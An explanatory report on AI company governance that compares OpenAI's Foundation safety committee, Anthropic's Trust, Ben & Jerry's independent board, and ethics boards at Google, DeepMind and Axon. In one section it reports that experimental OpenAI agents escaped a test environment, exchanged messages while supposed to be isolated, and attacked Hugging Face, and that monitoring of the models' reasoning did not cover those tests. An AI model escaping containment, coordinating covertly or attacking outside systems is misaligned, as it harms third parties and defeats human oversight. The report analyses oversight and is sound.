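If OpenAI's tests suggest, but don't prove, that a new model could help someone attack a power grid, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the model first. The group applies the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for dangerous capabilities, to assess whether the model has crossed a risk threshold, and it recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains.

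The company's leaders brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases. OpenAI set up this arrangement in 2024, when Peters described it in The Verge. The committee can accept the decision to release a model, ask for more data, require further safeguards or halt the release. If executives launched the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman, though the staff might revolt as they did in 2023. An attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the agreement.

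Until the committee acts, everyone who handles the evidence works for the company. Employees design the tests and interpret the results, and executives choose what to put in the briefing. If the Safety Advisory Group decides that the power grid result is too weak to matter, the committee may hear only that the model is below the threshold. Kolter has some protection against this because he can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and must receive whatever safety information the directors receive. But most of that information also comes from management.

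The committee could reduce this dependence by hiring people, but in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no sign that it had any staff of its own. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, mostly to give away money, and it had no chief executive. Under clause 13, the Foundation can use the company's employees, research and models free of charge if it reasonably needs them to support its mission. If the two disagree about what it needs, the Foundation's board decides.

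At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company was the part that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to dismiss the committee's role. Still, a few part-time directors cannot check the work of thousands of employees without help.

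In November 2026, OpenAI gave four outside organizations that study AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its systems for independent assessments (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). These organizations could tell the committee things that management has missed or played down.

### Two formal requests for delay

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. At the same trial, Kolter testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee's requests for more data had ended up delaying a release many other times, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

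This is better evidence than anything public about Anthropic's Trust, because Kolter gave it under oath and described the committee changing what the company did. But he did not name the models in that account or say how long the delays lasted, and a three-day pause to finish a test is very different from a three-month pause in which a rival takes the lead. Nobody may have resisted because OpenAI respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything that would seriously hurt the business. There is no public record of the committee halting a release outright.

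OpenAI has also slowed down on its own. In August 2026 it said it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, then an unreleased model, and it slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, Fortune published *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The slowdown shows that management will sometimes accept a delay, but not that the committee could have imposed one on executives who disagreed. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the committee either approved the release or chose not to block it.

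The Preparedness Framework is a weak basis for the committee's work. OpenAI can rewrite it, and as of September 2026 it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, because OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a narrower framework to comply with California and European rules. Not For Private Gain notes that violating the narrower framework can bring penalties under California law, and raises the concern that OpenAI will take the promises in the older one less seriously.

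### An attack that came before any release

The committee's power to halt releases could not have prevented the most serious known failure at OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was still training and testing these models, so the committee had no launch to halt.

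The committee also oversees development, and could have required better containment if it had known of the danger. There were warnings, and according to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages since May. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. The company's monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover the tests involved. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

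It is not public whether the committee knew about any of the earlier warnings. Its formal right to information would not have helped much during that last week, since executives could not pass on what they had not noticed. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation. It would be more useful to require staff to report every escape from a test environment directly to the committee before anyone restarts the test.

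In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta accuses both the Foundation and the company of endangering the public and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He relies on laws against unfair competition and nuisance, which apply to businesses generally, so the case may never test the clauses on the committee. But it shows that California is willing to take OpenAI to court over safety. It also puts the Foundation in the awkward position of being a co-defendant with the company it is supposed to supervise.

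### Nearly the same people on both boards

The Foundation has 11 directors, and nine of them, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Most of the people with the power to remove the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success together and "to avoid fragmented governance". This argument has some merit, because directors who know the business well are harder to mislead, and OpenAI's crisis in 2023 showed what can happen when directors act without the support of the people who run the company. But the overlap also removes much of the reason to have two boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for people in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* observed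 that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

In October 2025 Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That was already too strong, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier, and Kolter's testimony weakens the claim further. The criticism fits the full board better than the committee, because nobody has shown that the present board has overruled management on anything.

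Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six among the ten in office before September 2026. For example, Taylor runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the banks run by David Vélez and Robin Vince are OpenAI customers. Under the agreement with California, the company's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

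The committee has the same problem to a lesser degree. The Decoder listed its members in 2024 as Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Quora's chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are also directors of the company. If all three are still on the committee, they outnumber the two members who are not company directors.

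The second of those two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. He joined the Foundation's board and the committee on 9 September 2026 and, like Kolter, attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. His appointment met the requirement for another director who sits only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreement, concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

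Still, a board that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to choose Christiano. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he estimates a 4 percent risk of catastrophe from loss of control over AI within a year and 15 percent within three years. He writes that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. He also says he owns no OpenAI equity. He can understand a technical report without relying on executives to explain it, and no current Anthropic trustee can do this as well.

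Some readers of Christiano's statement doubted that he would speak out if the committee failed. One pointed to a non-disparagement agreement that he had signed when he left OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned in public. He gave a long explanation, which another reader found "pretty reasonable". Others asked whether the company might just ignore the committee. Christiano advised judging OpenAI by behavior that outsiders can verify, but his committee has so far published very little that they could use.

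### $167 billion in one company

The Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. The Foundation started the year with about $14 million on hand, so the value of nearly everything it owns depends on the company it oversees.

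If a halted release reduced OpenAI's share price by 10 percent, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity, more than 300 times the $41 million it gave away in 2025. Its directors could not have kept that money for themselves, but a director who cares about curing diseases might find it harder to give up $14 billion of research funding than a personal bonus.

Clause 8 forbids both the committee and the company's directors to consider stockholders' financial interests on safety matters. Because the Foundation is a stockholder, this should stop committee members from considering its endowment when they vote, but a court cannot easily tell whether they did.

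The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed over caution. It could in principle, but delaying a launch by three months would hardly affect a share price 15 years away. The Foundation's ordinary shares give it a more immediate incentive to avoid delays, and a listing would strengthen that incentive by repricing them every trading day.

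Anthropic's trustees don't face this problem, because the Trust's single share has no financial value. The Foundation could move closer to their position by gradually selling its ordinary shares and investing the money elsewhere. It would keep the Class N stock and have much less to lose from a halted release. Selling would weaken the protection against a shareholder vote to remove directors, but the trade seems worthwhile as long as the Foundation can choose their replacements.

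### The letter to the market regulator

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations, has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI disclose the risks of this structure before it sells shares. Coalition members Bracy and Orson Aguilar made the case in July 2026 in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026). They believe OpenAI would be the first charity to take a company it controls public.

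Bracy and Aguilar mainly warn investors that the Foundation must put its mission above the share price and could keep control of the board after selling its whole stake. It also has sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's charter does not define, so buyers cannot tell which products a committee might block. Bracy and Aguilar add that California's attorney general confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They want the regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI explains all this.

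Although the coalition has spent years trying to make the nonprofit stronger, its decision to warn investors about the nonprofit's strength makes sense. The regulator cannot order OpenAI to appoint more independent directors, but it can insist on an accurate description of the committee's powers. A registration statement would probably have to describe the unpublished contract, and the public could read that description.

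OpenAI says it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said its governance was stronger with people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and it credited the attorneys general with improving the framework. But OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked how it would preserve the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

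### The Foundation and Anthropic's Trust

| Question | OpenAI's Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The Foundation's board, where nine of 11 directors, including the chief executive, also sit on the company's board | The trustees, after notice to a committee of the company's board |
| What does it see? | Briefings from executives; two observers at the company's board meetings | Risk Reports after executives have approved them; briefings; information on request |
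| What can it stop? | Any release, on safety or security grounds; it can also replace all the company's directors | No release directly; it elects four of seven directors and must approve certain Risk Reports |
| Who can abolish it? | Only its own board can give up the Class N stock; ending the California agreement takes the attorney general's consent | A large enough majority of stockholders, even if the trustees object |

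OpenAI's Foundation has stronger powers than Anthropic's trustees. Its committee could halt the power grid model at a single meeting, while the trustees would have to persuade directors or replace them. The committee's authority to halt a release is also explicit. Kevin Frazier, an AI law specialist, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate requiring Anthropic to take the decision on a dangerous release to its board.

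Anthropic's trustees are more independent because none of them manages the company, sits on its board or has money in it. At OpenAI, Altman can take part in choosing the people who oversee him, unless he stays out of those decisions. Two of the committee's five members are free of that overlap, and replacing one of the others with a third such member would give them a majority. The Foundation could make that change without asking investors or amending the company's charter.

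The two structures would also fail in different ways. Anthropic's stockholders could remove trustees who were right about a dangerous model. At OpenAI, the committee could mistakenly block safe, useful models for years, and investors could do almost nothing to stop it because they vote only on the company's directors.

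## Ben & Jerry's independent board and its owners

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the companies agreed that a board Unilever did not choose would look after the brand's social activism. This gave outsiders formal power over Ben & Jerry's mission 23 years before Anthropic set up its Trust. Legal scholars who write about AI companies study the board because it has a long record and few others like it exist. Unilever's shares also trade on stock exchanges, so the board's decisions could cost public investors money.

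### The terms of the sale

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control after it listed in 1984 by holding shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever became the sole shareholder, but to get the deal it accepted unusual limits on its power.

Fried and Reiter, who examined the contracts, report that the new board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive. The other nine went to independent directors who chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could have one removed.

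| Matter | The independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Social mission | Had primary responsibility for preserving it | Had to let the board do this work |
| Brand | Could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways that harmed the brand's integrity | Held the remaining powers |
| Finance and operations | Had no formal power | Had primary responsibility |
| Chief executive | One or two members gave advice | Made the appointment after consulting them in good faith |
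| Charity | Divided up the company's yearly donations | Had to keep the donations going for at least ten years |

The board had only the powers that the contracts expressly gave it. The merger agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke the terms, but other clauses limited the independent directors' own power to sue, a limit that became very important 26 years later.

The contracts also listed 11 priorities for the mission, including sustainability, support for nonprofits and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The company's founding articles called the mission "progressive" but "nonpartisan". Its aims could evolve as long as they stayed consistent with the company's history.

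For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private, although the independent directors sometimes considered suing. By its own account, the board's best success in this period came in 2008, when it opposed the chief executive's proposal to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board argued that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. The board had no formal power over operations, so it must have won by persuasion or by the threat of a public fight.

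### Sales in Israeli-occupied territory

The businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel under license since the late 1980s. He also sold to Israeli settlements in occupied territory, and from about 2014 activists pressed the board to stop those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit research institute, became the board's chair in 2018. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

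Zinger could not renew his license without the company's consent, so the board's power over licensing worked at first. The board had less power over the brand's public statements. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, controlled the website and added a promise to "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position. The board also faced a legal obstacle, because Israeli law prohibited a company from selling in Israel while refusing to serve the settlements.

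The announcement set off the fall in Unilever's shares and the sales by state pension funds described earlier. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel. Fried and Reiter put the early loss in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, while Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. Part of the loss had other causes. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and in early 2022 made a failed bid for the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. The activist investor Nelson Peltz joined Unilever's board that July, and its chief executive announced his retirement in September.

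Zinger had sued over the license. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the Israeli business, including the rights to Ben & Jerry's name in Hebrew and Arabic, so he no longer needed a renewal. Although the board could block a license, it could not stop Unilever from transferring the business.

The board sued Unilever on 5 July 2022, after the transfer had closed. A federal judge declined to suspend the transfer, finding that the board had not shown irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and the lawsuit did not stop the sales. Unilever agreed to pay $2.5 million in each of the next two years to human rights organizations that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. In a later amendment, it promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

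### New lawsuits and a new owner

Unilever rejected the first two organizations that Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Unilever rejected her next choices too. In November 2024 the independent directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding payments and blocking four public statements about Israel. The *First Amended Complaint* by Ben & Jerry's lists the company as a plaintiff against its owner, alongside the directors.

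They later also accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Donald Trump and of removing the chief executive, David Stever, in March 2025 for supporting the brand's activism. Unilever says Stever resigned voluntarily (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). In either case, the board could not keep him, because the contract entitled it only to be consulted. Greenfield quit the company later in 2025.

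Unilever also controlled the payments of about $5 million a year to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity. It stopped them in June 2025, saying that the charity's trustees "have continued to resist basic oversight". The ten years of guaranteed donations had ended long before, but the charity argued that the sale agreement still required the payments, and in March 2026 the court let it join the lawsuit (McQuiston (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). By July the charity was warning that it might not be able to keep operating, while Ben & Jerry's new owner said it was "firmly committed" to funding the charity (Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

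That new owner was The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever created for its ice cream brands and listed in Amsterdam, London and New York in December 2025. Unilever kept a 19.9 percent stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026). Before the listing, Magnum warned investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "may pose certain risks" to its reputation and operations. The independent directors could not choose their new owner or stop the separation.

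### How the independent directors lost their seats

While separating from Unilever, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws, the internal rules that rank below the founding articles. It limited independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which ended the terms of Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign Magnum's code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had ties to the owners (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026)).

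The independent directors were protected against removal, but they lost their seats without anyone formally removing them. The former directors call this a purge, while Unilever calls it a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

The former directors asked Judge Kevin Castel for an emergency order before a board meeting on 15 April, and he refused. *The Rolling Cone*, a newsletter that sides with the former directors, reported that he still thought Unilever had probably breached the merger agreement. On 21 August he dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the charity could sue on the company's behalf. He acknowledged that the board's powers were "in tension" with the clauses on lawsuits, but said those powers "do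 not include the right to sue" for the company (Inklebarger (2026), in *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*).

The ruling addressed who could sue and left the accusations of censorship largely unexamined. Stempel writes that the former directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf for missed payments. The eligibility claim matters more because winning it might put some of them back on the board.

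Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its charitable foundation. The new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the company had added them improperly. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave it "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Under the 2000 terms, the old directors would have chosen the new ones, though the new directors may still turn out to be independent-minded.

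In March 2026 Mittal sued Unilever for defamation, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving (Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026)). In September Magnum accused her of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" conduct and of creating a toxic culture (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026)). Cohen believes Magnum is destroying the brand by stopping it from criticizing Trump, while Magnum says Ben & Jerry's is still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026)).

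### Fried and Reiter's argument

Fried and Reiter use this history to warn investors in AI companies. They disclose that Fried was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss. Their argument has five steps:

1. A company appoints "mission guardians" because it wants to serve society, distrusts directors chosen by investors, and believes that guardians can represent society instead.
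2. A social mission is so open-ended that the company cannot design pay or targets that reward guardians for serving it well.
3. Guardians who choose their own successors answer to nobody else either, which makes them "agents without principals".
4. Most critics expect such guardians to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all press for profit. But nothing stops guardians from doing too much.
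5. Guardians who do too much may cause "double trouble" by harming investors and also achieving the opposite of what they wanted.

"Ben & Jerry's risk" is the risk of double trouble. Unilever lost far more than the Ben & Jerry's brand was worth, and Zinger gained the right to sell the ice cream indefinitely. Fried and Reiter consider OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 a second case.

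Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors cannot remove them and "partly insulated" if a large enough majority of investors can. By this test, the OpenAI Foundation's directors are fully insulated and Anthropic's trustees are partly insulated. They also think conflict is less likely at Anthropic because the Trust's purposes include investors' returns, while the Foundation's mission does not.

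A trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey and a foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, and neither has had a similar collapse. Fried and Reiter answer these possible counterexamples by arguing that both controlling bodies need the company's profits to pay for their work. Hershey's trust supports a school, so it has much the same interests as other shareholders. A body that may have to stop a profitable AI model has a much sharper conflict with investors.

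They recommend that any company with guardians give investors an override like Anthropic's, and advise investors to be wary of companies without one. They also tell regulators not to rely on companies to appoint guardians voluntarily. They argue that guardians at only one or two companies would do little good if rivals took up the projects those guardians stopped.

**The argument has limits that its authors acknowledge.** They do not say that guardians always fail, and they do not know whether OpenAI's fully insulated guardians are good or bad for society. They accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little. They expect investors to leave trustees alone when humanity is truly in danger, but investors who are losing money may not recognize the danger.

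In May 2026 they expected a listing to dilute the Anthropic founders' stakes and so make it harder for the founders to block an override. That forecast has already proved wrong, because the Class F share gave the founders 50.1 percent of the general vote.

### Whether the board failed

A defender of the board could reply that conflict with the owner shows a guardian doing its job, since Unilever didn't need an independent board to make it do what it already wanted to do. Fried and Reiter partly agree, saying that guardians who harm investors but advance the mission may be working as intended. Their case against the board therefore depends on whether its decision backfired.

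The evidence for that is good but incomplete. The directors wanted to end the sales, which instead became permanent. But Ben & Jerry's no longer licenses them, and Zinger did not receive the English trademarks. If the directors mainly wanted to keep their company from taking part, they got some of what they wanted, along with the promise of money for Palestinian farmers. However, their 2021 statement objected to the ice cream being sold there at all.

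There is also disagreement about whom to blame. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, blames the unchecked power of a parent company that is its subsidiary's only shareholder. It argues that parents should owe such subsidiaries duties similar to those that directors owe a company. On that view, the board had too little power to defend a decision that the contract arguably allowed it to make.

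The two diagnoses are compatible because the directors had enough power to start a very expensive dispute but not enough to win it. An investor override would not have helped, because Unilever owned all the shares and could have used it on the first day. With an override in place, Cohen and Greenfield would have secured almost nothing for the mission when they sold the company.

Conflict with an owner is, by itself, weak evidence that a board is working well. Fried and Reiter argue that a position on Israel was neither part of the historical mission nor nonpartisan. That is debatable, because broad language about injustice supported the board's position. The board's planning is harder to defend. It announced a withdrawal that Israeli law made very difficult to carry out, and it had no plan for what to do if Unilever transferred the business. The 2008 factory dispute is a better example of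 the board doing its job.

### How well the comparison fits AI companies

**Trustees could support a safety objection with evidence more easily than a political one.** Further tests might show whether a model can help attack a power grid, but no experiment could have settled the argument over Israel. Trustees with strong test results would have a better chance than Mittal did of persuading investors and staff. They would also be less likely to provoke boycotts or trigger state laws, although the company would lose far more in sales.

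The outcome in Israel is still a useful warning, because the board tried to withdraw a product and someone else went on selling it. An AI company that shelves a model faces the same problem if a rival releases a similar one. Shelving the model may still be worthwhile if the delay gives power companies time to fix their systems, but trustees need to know what they expect to happen in that time.

Ownership differs even more. Unilever could replace Ben & Jerry's chief executive, direct its staff and sell its foreign business because it was the only shareholder and had kept control of operations. Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's Foundation choose most or all of the directors who appoint the chief executive, a power Ben & Jerry's board never had. Anyone who buys Anthropic's shares also chooses a company whose prospectus describes the Trust.

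Ben & Jerry's directors often needed a court to enforce their contractual rights, and a judge eventually ruled that they could not bring most of their claims. Anthropic's trustees can normally use their main power without going to court, by voting the Class T share.

Magnum's changes to the bylaws show that a right to choose directors can lose its value if someone else decides who is eligible. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had a right to choose their successors under the founding articles, but it did not keep them in their seats. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's charter before the listing prevented changes to the size of the board without the Trust's consent, unless the board grew and the Trust received at least half the new seats. That provision protects the Trust's majority against changes in board size, but it does not cover new qualifications for directors. Delaware law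 lets stockholders amend a company's bylaws, and bylaws can set qualifications for directors, so the founders might try to use their voting majority to exclude people the Trust wanted. A bylaw cannot override the charter, and a court might strike down one aimed at the Trust, but explicit protection in the charter would be safer.

A company can also put pressure on its independent overseers by withholding money. In 2022 Ben & Jerry's independent directors accused Unilever of refusing to pay them while they were suing it. Fried and Reiter understand that Anthropic must give the Trust a modest amount to cover its expenses. Trustees in a serious dispute with the company would need lawyers and technical advisers at once, so they would be safer with a reserve already in the Trust's own account.

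## Oversight boards that do not elect directors: Google, DeepMind, Axon and Meta

Ben & Jerry's independent directors had seats on the company's board and a contract that gave them specific powers. Technology companies have usually given outside critics much less power. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, the police equipment maker Axon, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up five oversight boards between 2014 and 2020, none of which could elect a director. Google, Axon and Meta already had public shareholders, so these boards worked under market pressures that Anthropic's trustees have only just begun to face.

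| Body | Who appointed it | What it could see | What it could stop | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not public; a private contract provided for it | Not public | In theory, Google's control of artificial general intelligence | No public record of any decision |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | DeepMind | All of the unit's work | Nothing | Ended after the unit's main product moved to Google |
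| Google's external council | Google | Whatever Google brought to it | Nothing | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Axon | Products in development | Nothing | Nine of 12 members resigned in 2022; a new council followed |
| Meta's Oversight Board | At first, Meta and the co-chairs it had chosen | Case files and Meta's answers to questions | Meta's decisions on individual posts | Has funding through 2028 |

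### DeepMind's ethics board and the failed talks

Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. According to 9to5Google, an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created". The details became public only in 2019, when Hodson described the deal in *DeepMind and Google*, a profile for The Economist's magazine *1843*.

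On paper, this power was far greater than what Anthropic's trustees have. But it applied only to artificial general intelligence, which did not yet exist, and the public accounts do not explain who would decide that DeepMind had created it. A laboratory is likely to approach general intelligence through a series of better models, and Google could turn each one into an ordinary product. The companies also kept the board's membership secret, so outsiders could not tell whether it ever met.

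DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for greater independence, evidently because they wanted more protection than the contract gave them. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. By then Google owned the laboratory and paid for its computers, so the managers had little bargaining power beyond the threat to leave.

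Google's control has since tightened. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) reports that employees saw this as a shift of power from London to California.

In May 2026 DeepMind staff who wanted to form a union asked for an independent ethics oversight body, Fortune (2026) reported. They also wanted Google to restore a promise, dropped in February 2025, not to develop AI for weapons. Google rejected their request for union recognition but offered talks, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The request for an independent body suggests that the staff did not think the one promised in 2014 was doing its job.

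### The reviewers of DeepMind's health unit

DeepMind was much more open about its health unit, which worked with British public hospitals. When it launched the unit in February 2016, it announced a panel of nine independent reviewers. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, wrote that the company had picked people "who could be angry and critical" (Suleyman and King, 2017, *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*). Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*.

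DeepMind's oversight board met four times a year and published annual reports. Few outside bodies at technology companies have had such good terms. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society praised DeepMind for giving the board unfettered access and its own budget without requiring non-disclosure agreements, according to the Science Media Centre.

In their first report, in 2017, the reviewers raised questions about data governance and about how DeepMind dealt with patients and other affected groups. In 2018 they told DeepMind Health to be "more transparent about its business model", as Digital Health reported in *Deepmind Health should be ‘more transparent about business model’* (2018). They also examined the unit's relationship with Alphabet and proposed 12 principles for health technology companies. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) attached the unit's contracts with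 four hospital organizations to its report so readers could check the terms.

The panel came too late to prevent the unit's most serious legal problem. In 2017 Britain's privacy regulator found that a hospital had illegally transferred patient records to DeepMind for Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury (BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018)). DeepMind began working with the hospital in July 2015, before it appointed any reviewers.

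The transfer of Streams and its team to Google Health was announced in November 2018, five months after the report on DeepMind's ties to Alphabet, according to the hospital, Royal Free London. The reviewers' panel ended after the move. Like the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the reviewers oversaw only one part of a larger company and had no say when the parent company reorganized it.

### Google's council of nine days

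Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the former diplomat William Burns. They were to meet four times that year to discuss some of Google's hardest questions, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google itself would publish a report on the discussions.

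A group called Googlers Against Transphobia started a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, from Google's AI ethics council. Nearly 2,500 Google employees and more than 300 outsiders soon signed it, according to Common Dreams (2019). MIT Technology Review reported that some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, whose company develops autonomous systems for the defense industry. Another member declined to serve (Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*).

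On 4 April Google ended the council before its first meeting, saying it was "going back to the drawing board". Google had wanted a range of opinions, which is reasonable for an advisory body, but employees treated each choice of member as a sign of the company's values because Google had picked them all. Google dropped the council within days of the petition, which suggests that its staff had more influence over the company than eight advisers would have had.

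### Axon and its ethics board

Axon makes Taser electroshock weapons and most of the body cameras that American police wear. It launched an AI ethics board in April 2018, while it was considering face recognition for the cameras, as Segarra reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (2018).

The board concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. Axon accepted this conclusion in 2019 and announced that it "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body camera", according to *Axon (formerly Taser) says facial recognition on police body cams is unethical*. It also followed the board's advice to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

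It is hard to tell how much the board's advice changed. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, later wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (2025) that police agencies wanted face recognition but the technology was not ready for responsible use. If Axon already had doubts, the advice made it easier to refuse customers but may not have changed the decision.

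In spring 2022 Axon asked its oversight board about a small trial of Taser-armed drones that police might use instead of firearms. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also worked out what controls a trial would need and began writing a public report.

On 2 June, after a gunman killed children at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to install such drones in schools and other public places, with cameras streaming live video. Board members had pleaded with the company not to go ahead. Four days after the announcement, nine of the 12 resigned, writing in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. At least one of the four who had supported the small trial must have been among them. Axon halted the project as they left,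 according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

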